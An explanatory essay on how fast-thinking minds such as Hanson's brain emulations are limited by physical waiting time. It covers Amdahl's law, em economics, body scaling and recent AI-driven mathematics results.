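# Fast minds and projects that must wait for the physical world

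## Fast thinking and slow events

A fast mind is one that does the same thinking as an ordinary human brain in less clock time. The speedup, k, is how many times faster it thinks. Calendar time is what clocks in the outside world measure. Subjective time is time as the mind lives it, and equals calendar time multiplied by k. At k = 1,000, a mind lives through 1,000 years of experience in one calendar year.

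Much of the writing on fast minds concerns brain emulations, which the economist Robin Hanson calls ems. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that brain would. In the em economy Hanson describes in *The Age of Em* (2016), the typical em is a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times faster than a human.

The case for such speeds is that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and electronic signals can travel faster than nerve signals. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) infer in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions of times faster, given enough hardware. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, assumes a smaller speedup of 10 to 100 times for advanced AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*.

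To a mind this fast, the outside world barely seems to move. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024), describes a teacup dropped in front of a mind that runs 10,000 times faster than a brain. The mind watches the cup fall for several hours and has time to order a new one before it lands. (A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so it would feel closer to an hour and a quarter.) Hanson's early essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) notes that communication delays would also make the Earth feel bigger. His later book estimates that kilo-ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without a noticeable lag.

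Bostrom also estimates that the mind in the teacup example could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This is true if the thesis needs only library research. If it needs a year of measurements, it would take that year plus the afternoon of writing, and the year would seem like 10,000 years to the mind doing the work.

### Thinking time and waiting time

Any project divides into two parts. Thinking time, C, covers the reading, reasoning and deciding, measured by how long they would take at human speed. Waiting time, W, is the calendar time that processes outside the mind take up. A mind with speedup k gets through the thinking in C/k and waits as long as anyone else, so the project takes

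T = C/k + W.

An ordinary person has k = 1, so the project takes them C + W. The total speedup is the ratio of the two durations, (C + W) / (C/k + W). As k increases, C/k approaches zero and W stays the same, so the speedup approaches (C + W)/W, or 1 + C/W, but never exceeds it.

If a project needs one year of thinking and one year of waiting, a person finishes it in two years. A mind at k = 1,000 does the thinking in just under nine hours and finishes in 1.001 years, though the wait feels like 1,000 years to it.

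| Speedup k | Calendar length | Total speedup | How long the wait feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1 | 1 year |
| 10 | 1.1 years | 1.82 | 10 years |
| 100 | 1.01 years | 1.98 | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 1.001 years | 1.998 | 1,000 years |

Most of the gain has arrived by k = 10. Beyond that, extra speed mainly makes the wait feel longer.

The ratio C/W also shows how much a project can benefit from faster thinking. A mind whose k equals C/W reaches exactly half the ceiling, because its thinking takes as long as its waiting. With a hundred years of thinking and one of waiting, the ceiling is 101. A thinking speedup of 100 shortens the project to two years, and a speedup of 1,000 shortens it to 1.1 years. The project speeds up by the full factor k only when W is zero, as in a purely cognitive project such as a mathematical proof.

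Computer engineers know this result as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl of IBM. Amdahl (1967) argued against the trend of building computers from many processors. About 40% of the instructions in production runs managed data in steps that had to run in sequence, so extra processors could not speed them up. Amdahl thought a dedicated machine might halve that share but was unlikely to reduce it by a factor of three, which limited the overall speed to five to seven times the sequential rate. The paper has no equations, but in the law's modern form, if p is the share of the original time that gets faster, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k). Substituting C/(C + W) for p gives the ratio above. Amdahl's bottleneck was itself computation, so a faster single processor would have eased it. A fast mind is equivalent to that faster processor, but its bottleneck is waiting for physical events,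 which faster thinking does not shorten.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, apply the same formula to a hypothetical three-year biomedical project. They allot 24 months to cognitive work and 12 to physical work, including three months of biological processes that cannot be sped up. Making the cognitive work 100 times faster shortens the project from 36 months to 12.2. If robots also do the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster, the total falls to 3.6 months. The three fixed months then make up 83% of the project, up from 8%.

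The possible speedup depends on the ratio of C to W, and estimates of that ratio vary widely even within one field. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a biomedical project, so doing them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the time. The eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed put cognitive tasks at 73% of their own projects. Much of the gap comes from how tasks are classified. The survey counted everything except carrying out the experiment as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication, but an author who thinks 1,000 times faster does not get a journal's decision any sooner. The months spent waiting for that decision belong in W, and moving them there lowers the ceiling on the speedup.

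*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) derives a limit of about ten times on how much AI can speed up research. It assumes that AI speeds up the routine 90% of scientific labour but not the remaining 10%, which is serial insight. A fast mind needs less time for that insight, so the limit does not apply to it.

The formula makes two simplifications. First, it assumes that thinking and waiting happen in turn, whereas people often think while an experiment runs. Overlap helps the slow mind more than the fast one. A person who could fit the year of thinking into the year of waiting would finish in one year, and so would a kilo-em. Second, the formula treats W as fixed, which is the main point of disagreement. A mind with centuries to spare might design one experiment that replaces five, or rule out most candidates by simulation before any lab work. Amodei expects the pace of the world to constrain intelligence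 heavily at first, but expects intelligence to find ways around many of the constraints over time. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, an essay from Los Alamos National Laboratory, grants that reasoning can extract far more from existing evidence, but points out that no model has access to a measurement that nobody has made. The extent to which thought can replace experiment varies by field.

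### Latency and throughput

Latency is how long one experiment takes from start to result. Throughput is how many experiments a laboratory finishes in a given period. Twelve benches side by side finish twelve month-long experiments in a month, where a single bench would need a year, but each experiment still takes a month.

Reports of faster laboratories often don't distinguish throughput from the time a single experiment takes. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite an automated chemistry system that ran 16 samples in parallel and completed 688 experiments in eight days. By hand, at half a day each, the experiments would have taken 344 days, so the system was about 40 times faster. But if all 16 places were always full, each experiment took roughly four and a half hours, or about half a working day. On this estimate, nearly all of the gain was in throughput, and a chemist who needed one particular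 result would have waited about as long as before.

Throughput is usually easier to improve than latency, as the history of computing shows. Patterson (2004), in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing*, compared disks, memory chips, local networks and processors over 20 to 25 years. Bandwidth, the throughput of data, improved 120 to 2,200 times, while latency improved only 4 to 20 times. One reason is that a signal needs time to cross a chip or a network, and adding wires does not shorten the distance. Lower latency also tends to raise throughput, but the reverse does not hold. For example, spinning a disk faster improves both, while packing more data along each track improves only throughput.

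How long a fast mind must wait depends heavily on whether its experiments need each other's results. If n experiments are independent and the laboratory has room for all of them, the wait is a single latency, L. If each needs the result of the one before, the wait is n × L, and extra laboratory space doesn't shorten it. For twelve month-long experiments, a kilo-em waits about 83 subjective years if they are independent and 1,000 if they form a chain. Amodei concedes that because experiments often have to follow one another, a large project such as a cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce. But he argues in the same essay that many of biology's big discoveries, perhaps most, are independent of each other and could be worked on in parallel.

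A project with spare throughput can also reduce latency somewhat by starting experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Processors do this when they predict the next instruction and start on it early, and Patterson lists prediction among the standard ways of coping with slow responses. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and each result selects one of two possible next experiments. A laboratory that ran every branch at once would have its answer in the time one experiment takes, but it would run 1,023 experiments instead of ten. With twenty steps, it would run more than a million. The method fails altogether if an experiment needs material that the previous one produces, or if nobody could have listed the options beforehand. Where the method can work, fast thinking helps, because a mind with decades to reflect between results can discard most of the branches before anyone runs them.

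### What the mind waits for

Some waits come from the process being studied. Cells divide at their own rate, and tumours take time to grow. One researcher in the survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues planned to measure an effect three months after an intervention, and better equipment would not have shortened that wait. To shorten this kind of wait, researchers have to find a different experiment that answers the same question, such as one that uses cells in a dish instead of live animals.

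Equipment and supply chains also cause delays. DeBardeleben notes that particle accelerators have limited beam time and telescopes have observing schedules, and Blekhman adds lead times for reagents and waiting lists at shared facilities. Money and organisation can remove much of this delay. One protein-engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed took six months, including shipping delays. Its team thought better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

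Projects must also wait for other people. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, according to Blekhman, and ethics approvals average between 50 and 138 days in the studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected. In one of those studies, peer review took 17 weeks, although a reviewer spends only about six hours on each round. A kilo-em would experience 17 weeks as about 326 years. Reviewers running at the same speed would finish the reading in seconds, but some delay would remain wherever a decision needs approval from an institution that works on an ordinary human schedule.

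A single project usually contains all of these waits, and each needs its own remedy. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory that could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the platform's six modules designs drugs. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. These steps addressed the waits for equipment and people, but they don't make mice respond faster to a drug. If a drug's effect shows only after three months, the experiment would still take that long.

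### The worth of the extra years

Hanson notes that ems could temporarily vary their speed, so a fast mind need not wait at full speed. A kilo-em that slowed to human pace for the year-long wait in the example above would finish on the same date after two subjective years instead of 1,001, but it would give up 999 years of experience. Shulman and Bostrom hold that subjective time is the right measure of how much well-being a longer life adds, though the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises the possibility, in *Welfare and felt duration*, that felt duration does not matter to welfare in itself. If subjective time does count, the extra years seem worth having as long as enough worthwhile projects can go forward while the slow ones wait.

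## Brain emulations with jobs in the physical world

Hanson's ems work to pay for the computer hardware, energy, cooling and space they need, and in the economy he describes, wages barely cover these costs. An em's speed therefore depends on what somebody will pay for, and speed is worth less in a job that involves slow physical processes. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most ems to work hard for half or more of their waking hours. He first took up the subject in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and developed it on his blog and in *The Age of Em*, which he revised in 2018.

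Most ems in the book work in virtual offices, and only a minority have robotic bodies. Hanson told Gizmodo that physical workers might assemble or clean things, in bodies sized and shaped for the task, while most ems would do desk jobs such as engineering or finance. But a desk job can still depend on the physical world. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that a virtual world for real work has to reflect the things the work is about, unlike one for leisure, which can be anything its users like. A kilo-em engineer might spend a subjective month on the plans for a bridge and finish them in 44 minutes, but building the bridge would take far longer.

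### The price of speed

Running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much. Hanson attributes this on his blog, Overcoming Bias, to the way the brain works in parallel, through huge numbers of cells whose signals change far more slowly than those in electronic circuits. One circuit can therefore simulate many cells in turn. If each circuit simulates 1,000 cells when the em runs at human speed, then giving each circuit only 500 lets it update them all in half the time. The em thinks twice as fast but needs twice as many circuits.

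Hanson thinks the cost of running a brain emulation, or em, is proportional to its speed until it reaches perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, cost grows faster than speed and approaches infinity at a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed. Very slow ems also cost more than their speed would suggest, because the hardware has to store the whole mind however slowly the mind runs.

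Within the proportional range, a subjective year costs the same at any speed. The budget for one kilo-em would also run 1,000 ems at human speed, who together would do as much thinking. An employer gains by choosing the kilo-em only if it helps to have the thoughts sooner or all in one mind.

Waiting also costs money, because a kilo-em that runs at full speed during an experiment pays 1,000 times as much for hardware as an em at human speed. On a subsistence wage it could hardly afford this, and would have to slow down or find other paid work until the results came in.

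### Choosing a speed

Hanson's post gives seven reasons for choosing one speed over another. The most important for physical work is the natural period of the limb or machine the em controls, which is the time it takes to swing or vibrate once after a push. A controller that reacts much more slowly than this cannot correct a movement before it goes wrong. Reacting much faster might sometimes help, but Hanson thinks it costs too much. Human limbs have natural periods of a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are similar.

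By this rule, many physical jobs need no speedup. A crane hook on 25 metres of cable swings about once every ten seconds, so an operator at human speed is fast enough. Hanson wrote in 1994 that most physical processes would at first still suit human speeds, so the hardware for a much faster worker might not pay for itself. He added that faster speeds would become more economical once whole communities of ems had settled on them.

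Several of the other reasons concern how ems deal with other minds. Ems who often talk to each other want similar speeds, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster, with each common speed about eight times the next slowest. Ems who deal with humans would run at close to human speed. The faster side in a negotiation has more time to think, which is one reason he expects leaders to run fast.

Hanson also suggests running emulations at high speed during sleep and leisure, so that they are seldom away from the job. If the crane operator worked for twelve hours at human speed and then took twelve subjective hours off at 1,000 times that speed, the crane would stand idle for only 43 seconds. Apart from any cost of switching hardware, the time off would cost no more than it would at human speed.

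Extra speed can also finish a project sooner, which matters in a race with competitors or when the project would otherwise take much of the economy's doubling time. Hanson expects em firms to finish large projects on time more often, though not necessarily on budget, by speeding up the ems in any section that falls behind. He adds that factors other than thinking speed may limit a project's duration. Time spent on these factors is part of the waiting time, W. If a section has fallen behind because its concrete has not set, running its engineers faster raises the cost without finishing the section sooner.

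### Bodies that keep up

A kilo-em would find a human-sized robot body very slow. Raising an arm takes a person about half a second, which a kilo-em would experience as more than eight minutes. Hanson therefore proposes giving it a smaller body.

If a limb shrinks to 1/n of its length and keeps its shape, its mass falls by a factor of n³. The force of a muscle depends on its cross-section, so it falls by a factor of only n². The limb can therefore accelerate n times as fast, and it has only 1/n as far to go. The time needed to cover a distance d from rest at acceleration a is √(2d/a), so each movement takes 1/n as long. Vibrations travel through a given material at a speed that does not depend on the limb's size, so the shorter limb also vibrates n times as fast.

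A body that suits a speedup of k should therefore be about 1/k of human height. If a human is 1.8 metres tall, a speedup of 260 gives a body 7 millimetres tall, the example in Hanson's 1994 essay. A kilo-em's body would be 1.8 millimetres tall, which The Age of Em rounds to two.

A reader on Overcoming Bias objected that Hanson's tiny workers rest on many assumptions, including that a fast em could not use a full-sized body that moves faster. The reply, evidently from Hanson, was that the link between speed and size follows from basic physics, and that the two-millimetre figure applies only to an em that runs at the corresponding speed and wants natural control of its body. The scaling argument supports him. A hand on the small body moves at the same number of metres per second as a human hand but has less far to go. A full-sized arm sped up 1,000 times would swing its hand at about two kilometres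 per second, faster than a rifle bullet, and the stresses inside it would be a million times greater. The same reader asked why a boss would need a body at all when emails might do. Hanson would presumably agree for the majority of ems, who work in virtual offices.

Small bodies would have trouble shedding heat. The 7-millimetre body would use about 16 watts if engineers could build the tiny mechanical computers that Eric Drexler proposed. That is less than a human brain uses, but the heat would have to escape through about a quarter of a square centimetre of skin. If it escaped only as radiation, the skin would reach roughly 1,800 kelvin, close to the melting point of iron. Hanson therefore imagines such ems glowing like Tinkerbell in air, or living underwater to keep cool. The later book relies on reversible computers, which would use much less energy than a human brain running at the same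 speed.

Gravity does not follow the rule either. The period of a freely swinging leg depends on the square root of its length, so a leg 1,000 times shorter swings only about 32 times as fast. An object dropped from head height lands in about 0.6 seconds for a person, but would take 19 subjective seconds for a kilo-em. Measured against the em's own height and sense of time, gravity is 1,000 times weaker. Hanson notes this effect and adds that winds would seem stronger. A kilo-em could not walk by letting its weight carry it forward, as people do, so it would have to push itself along or cling to surfaces.

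Real animals also speed up less than the simple rule predicts. Among hopping, trotting and running animals, the rate at which the body bounces rises roughly as the one-fifth power of the reduction in mass. The trend comes from animals far larger than a kilo-em, but if it continued down to a billionth of human mass, a kilo-em's body would bounce about 80 times as fast as ours instead of 1,000. Engineers could do better by building a robot with stiff limbs and strong motors, but not just by shrinking an animal.

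Small animals tend to have faster senses. According to Reducing Suffering's *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?*, Healy and colleagues (2013) found that animals with smaller bodies and faster metabolisms generally see flicker in lights that look steady to larger animals. This fits Hanson's idea that reaction times should match the body, although the differences between species are far less than a factor of 1,000.

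Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence*, in the passage about a slowly falling teacup. He expects a very fast mind to prefer digital objects, or to handle physical ones with nanoscale manipulators, because small limbs can move faster than large ones. At a speedup of 10,000, a body that could keep up with the mind would be about a fifth of a millimetre tall. At a million, it would be the size of a bacterium, too small to hold a brain. The mind would have to run elsewhere and control its limbs remotely. Hanson also considers this arrangement in the 1994 essay.

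### Distance and delay

A mind that operates a remote body, or talks to another mind, has to wait for signals. Hanson's 15-kilometre limit on kilo-em meetings comes from requiring this delay to be shorter than the participants' reaction time. If a person reacts in a tenth of a second, a kilo-em reacts in a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough to go 15 kilometres and back. Optical fibre carries signals at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which would reduce the limit to about 10 kilometres.

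The distance shrinks in proportion to speed, from 15,000 kilometres for ordinary people to 15 metres for minds a million times faster. Bostrom observes that light is roughly a million times faster than a jet plane. To a mind running a million times faster, sending a message across the world would therefore seem to take about as long as the flight does to a passenger.

Most long-distance trips in The Age of Em consist of sending a copy of the em's mind as data to new hardware, but goods have to travel physically. A van crossing 15 kilometres of city at 50 kilometres an hour takes 18 minutes, which is twelve and a half days to a kilo-em, an em running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson concludes that ems would make things very close to where they use them and would have little interest in space travel. A seven-month journey to Mars would last more than 580 subjective years for a kilo-em.

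### Large objects and slow processes

A small body is also weak. Muscle force falls with the square of height, so a body 1,000 times shorter has a millionth of the strength. If a person can lift 50 kilograms, the equivalent kilo-em can lift 50 milligrams. That is a lot for its weight, but raising one 2.5-kilogram brick would take 50,000 kilo-ems. Ems need large machines to move anything large, and because those machines have long natural periods, by Hanson's rule they are best run by slow operators.

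Small size helps with some chemical work. Heat and dissolved substances spread through a small vessel much sooner than through a large one, because the time needed is proportional to the square of the distance. But once the ingredients are mixed, the reaction rate depends on temperature, concentration and any catalyst. A reaction that takes an hour under given conditions still takes an hour in a smaller vessel, and a kilo-em would experience it as six weeks. Builders commonly test concrete 28 days after pouring it, which would feel like 77 years. Crops and animals also grow no faster when the em tending them has a small body.

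Hanson expects the em economy to adapt its products to its pace. Ems would put up buildings quickly from modular units and would not expect them to last as long as ours. Such changes can shorten W considerably for goods that can be made by a quicker process, but they help much less when a scientist wants to know how something behaves over ten years.

### Careers and long projects

Even if an em could afford to wait, it might retire before the results arrived. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, as other complex systems do, so that after a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. If the limit is 200 subjective years, a kilo-em's career lasts 73 calendar days, and a ten-year project would span fifty such careers, one after another.

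However, the limit applies to the time an em experiences, and an em can avoid experiencing the wait. An em could run at up to 20 times human speed and still work through a ten-year project without a break before retiring. A faster one could slow down between results. Hanson's ems can also afford to save copies of themselves every few subjective minutes, so a researcher could store a copy on the day an experiment starts and switch it on when the data arrive, no older and with the plan fresh in mind. For an experiment that needs an hour's attention every month, a firm could make a short-lived copy each time. Hanson calls such copies spurs and expects most ems at any moment to be spurs.

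A stored copy would still wake to a changed world. Hanson estimates that the em economy might double every month, and that the era might last only a year or two before something stranger replaced it. On that estimate, a ten-year project begun at the start of the era would finish years after the era had ended.

The monthly doubling also explains why Hanson makes the typical em a kilo-em, a mind that runs at about 1,000 times human speed. He told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that such an em experiences roughly a century during one doubling and then has to retire. It can therefore learn a job once and practise it for a whole career before the economy changes much. Slower ems would see their jobs change during their careers.

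### How growth looks from inside

A month feels like 83 years to a kilo-em, which runs 1,000 times faster than a human. If the em economy doubled every month, its growth would seem explosive to humans but sluggish to the ems who produce it, at about 0.8% per subjective year. Our own economy doubles about every 15 years, as Hanson notes in a talk on the book, which works out to 4.7% a year. Any em that runs more than 180 times faster than a human would see slower growth than we do.

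| Speedup k | Matching body height | Comfortable meeting distance | Calendar length of a 200-year career | How long one monthly doubling feels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 m | 15,000 km | 200 years | 1 month |
| 260 | 7 mm | 58 km | 9 months | 22 years |
| 1,000 | 1.8 mm | 15 km | 73 days | 83 years |
| 10,000 | 0.18 mm | 1.5 km | 7 days | 833 years |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0018 mm | 15 m | 1¾ hours | 83,000 years |

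Growth at this rate would make slow projects very expensive to finance. If investments doubled every month, as the economy would, they would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Investors would therefore fund a year-long experiment only if they expected it to return at least 4,096 times their initial investment. A century of pure thought by a kilo-em takes only five weeks, so it would have to return little more than twice its cost. On Hanson's figures, investors would strongly favour projects that consist mostly of thinking.

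The figures are open to doubt. One of Hanson's two arguments for monthly doubling starts from a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long to make, the machine could copy itself in a week. If it took ten times as long, copying would take five weeks. His other argument extrapolates from earlier eras. Farming societies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial societies grew much faster still. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

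The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the book for Econlib (2016), finds both arguments very weak. Caplan objects that hundreds of bottlenecks slow real growth, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and suitable land. If ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at their usual pace. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate of the world economy. At twice the current rate, the economy would double about every seven and a half years, which a kilo-em would experience as 7,500 years.

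Caplan has the stronger argument about the printer. The time it takes to print parts is a poor guide to how fast an economy can grow when mines, power stations and building permits also have to keep up. An economy can double every month only if most of what it builds takes weeks instead of years, so Hanson's estimate also assumes away much of the waiting a fast mind would face. If Caplan is right, more of that waiting remains, but investors have much less reason to abandon slow projects, because waiting a year loses them only about a tenth of their money's value.

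### Why faster thinking adds little growth

Hanson does not expect much of this growth to come from speed, and he lists the idea that faster minds mean faster growth among the myths about the subject. Economists often make a similar point about technology in general. As Planned Obsolescence's *Could AI accelerate economic growth?* explains, most inventions raise output once, after which growth continues at its normal rate. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 5% annually. If faster managers cut out delays and raise its output to 150, it still grows by 5% the next year.

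In Hanson's account, growth comes mainly from the supply of workers. Slow human population growth holds back the present economy. Factories could make the hardware for new ems as quickly as they make machines, and each copy would already be trained. A kilo-em costs as much as 1,000 human-speed ems, so a given budget buys no more labour when ems run faster.

One reply is that faster researchers would make discoveries sooner, and that discoveries raise growth. Planned Obsolescence suggests that advanced AI might be an exception to the usual pattern because it could enormously increase research effort. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson responds to people who told him that a million ems, each a million times faster than a human, could finish three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He answers that such a workforce would cost as much as a trillion human-speed ems, so the economy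 would have to grow a great deal before anyone could pay for it. He adds that most innovation does not come from formal research, and that where economists have measured the effect of extra researchers, progress rises with roughly the square root of their number. By that rule, 1,000 times as many researchers would make about 32 times as much progress.

AI has since advanced far faster than Hanson forecast in that post, but his point about cost does not depend on the forecast. The square root is harder to apply to speed. A thousand researchers working side by side for a year will duplicate some work and cannot build on results the others have not yet reached, while one researcher with a thousand years can do everything in order. Extra speed may therefore bring more progress than extra people, at least in fields where experiments are quick. Hanson thinks a field that depends only moderately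 on physical processes can spend more to compensate and lose little speed, but he does not claim this for fields that depend on them heavily.

### A lifetime on one system

Writing software is one of the jobs best suited to a very fast em. A large program usually needs a team, whose members spend much of their time explaining their parts to each other. In his post on em speeds, Hanson says it is especially tempting to have one very fast em write an entire large, intricate system. That em would be less expert in some parts than a specialist and would lose time switching between parts, but it would know how every part worked. In the book, he suggests that very fast individuals or small teams might spend their entire subjective lives building one system.

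Suppose the program needs 150 years of one programmer's work. A single kilo-em could write it in 55 days and retire soon afterwards. It would use as much hardware as 1,000 human-speed ems working for the same 55 days, so the buyer would be paying for a unified design as well as early delivery.

Even this project involves some waiting, because the em has to run the program to find out whether it works. A kilo-em would wait a subjective week for a ten-minute test. Hanson remarked in 1994 that a fast mind would find computers slower and less useful. He later predicted that ems would largely give up software that has to run one step at a time, because speeding up minds does not speed up individual circuits.

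## Mathematics and other work done in thought

Unlike a programmer, a mathematician doesn't have to run anything, because a proof is correct if each step follows from the ones before it. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a mathematician can write them as 2m and 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(m + n), which is even by definition. Pure mathematics is the clearest example of a purely cognitive project because it works only with symbols and no outside event can affect the result. A proof that needs 30 years of human thought would take a kilo-em 11 days.

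In practice, mathematicians often wait for each other. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation* reports that formal verification came only in November 2026. A kilo-em would have experienced those 13 years as 13,000 years.

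### How a computer checks a proof

Formal verification can remove most of the wait for a proof to be checked. The author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, which breaks each line of the argument into steps basic enough for a program to check. If a step doesn't follow, the program rejects it and the author can try again at once. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem expresses the intended claim, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

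Until recently, translating a proof into Lean was slow work for experts. In early September 2026, Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By 9 November, its researchers had cut the time to 30 hours. Quanta Magazine also reports that the start-up Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood. In the process, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

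The checker runs on ordinary computers, so a kilo-em would experience a one-minute check as nearly 17 hours. It could work on another part of the proof in the meantime.

### The local smoothing conjecture

AI systems that can translate their own arguments into Lean can check their own work, and a great many new proofs appeared in 2026. One of the most important settled the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991.

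Roughly speaking, the conjecture is that extreme focusing cannot last for any wave, in any number of dimensions. For example, a circular ripple whose wavelength is one ten-thousandth of its starting radius grows about 100 times higher as it closes in on its centre, but the peak lasts only about a ten-thousandth as long as the journey there. The focusing is therefore much weaker when averaged over the whole journey.

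Other famous conjectures follow from this one, including the Kakeya conjecture, which is about sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, as Epoch AI's *New bounds for arithmetic Kakeya* explains, but according to the conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. This follows from local smoothing because mathematicians can build a wave out of narrow beams. If segments in every direction could fit into a set of lower dimension, beams sent along them would overlap for a long time and produce the lasting focus that local smoothing rules out.

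Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019. Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025, but their proof did not carry over directly to four or more dimensions, as the Chinese news report *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (爱范儿, 2026) points out. On 18 October 2026, a model built by OpenAI proved local smoothing in every dimension. The proof relied on a new auxiliary partial differential equation. It also settled the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, another central problem, in every dimension.

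OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked outside experts how to handle the result and, on their advice, released the proof as the model had written it. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, eight days after the proof. A kilo-em would have experienced the day of formalisation as almost three years and the full eight days as 22 years.

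The local smoothing result was one of many that year. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI called this the first time AI had solved a prominent open problem on its own. By August the company had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and in September its model solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The local smoothing announcement also included a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Hundreds of papers had relied on this assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is to solve.

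The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of these problems in full and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Even a problem with no waiting time can need a great deal of thinking. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, and more than nine-tenths of its attempts led to no published result.

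### When mathematics needs a computer

Some mathematical questions need calculations that no one can do by thought alone. The search for elliptic curves of high rank is an example. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and mathematicians look for solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at another solution, x = 1.29, y = 0.383. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many more. The rank is the number of independent starting solutions from which all the others can be generated, apart from a finite number of exceptions, and for this curve it is 1.

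Nobody has a method for producing a curve of any desired rank. Searchers generate large families of curves, score each curve with a quick calculation, and look for solutions on the most promising ones. The last record set before AI was used in the search took 18 years, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. Anthropic's Claude then found curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that it beat the old record in days.

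In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li found a curve of rank at least 32, the only one known at the time, according to a social media post by theHigherGeometer (2026). The two large coefficients in its equation have 71 and 106 digits. Finding the curve was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Andrej Dujella's web page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 independent solutions, and a computer can confirm almost instantly that each fits the equation.

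Thinking faster does not make a computing cluster test each curve any faster, so if a search takes the cluster a week, a kilo-em waits 19 subjective years for the results. It could spend that time devising a better search, and the drop from years to days suggests that better methods or more machines can greatly shorten the work.

For a digital mind, thinking also uses computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's executives, about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, at a cost of millions of dollars. The solution took 88 hours, so if every agent worked throughout, they did about 100 agent-years of work. Most problems need far less computing power. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the 6 October release used as much as about three hours of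 thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot service.

### Fields without a checker

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that mathematics previews what will happen in AI research. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but three years later they were solving famous open problems. Patel thinks they succeeded largely by persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that AI research rewards the same strengths. Solving one well-defined problem after another should be even more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while the companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training more efficient. Patel expects automated AI research to produce systems that match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

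The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that proof is only part of mathematics, and he sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that these systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says that the October results might be a step towards general intelligence, or might come from a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. In a conversation that OpenAI hosted in March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, noted that AI helps most where verification is strong.

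In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel rejects the idea that present models can already automate all white-collar work, and says that they lack some basic learning abilities. His argument is strongest for fields where a computer can score each attempt, and weaker for fields where experts disagree about what counts as a good answer, since success at proofs is little evidence of good judgement there.

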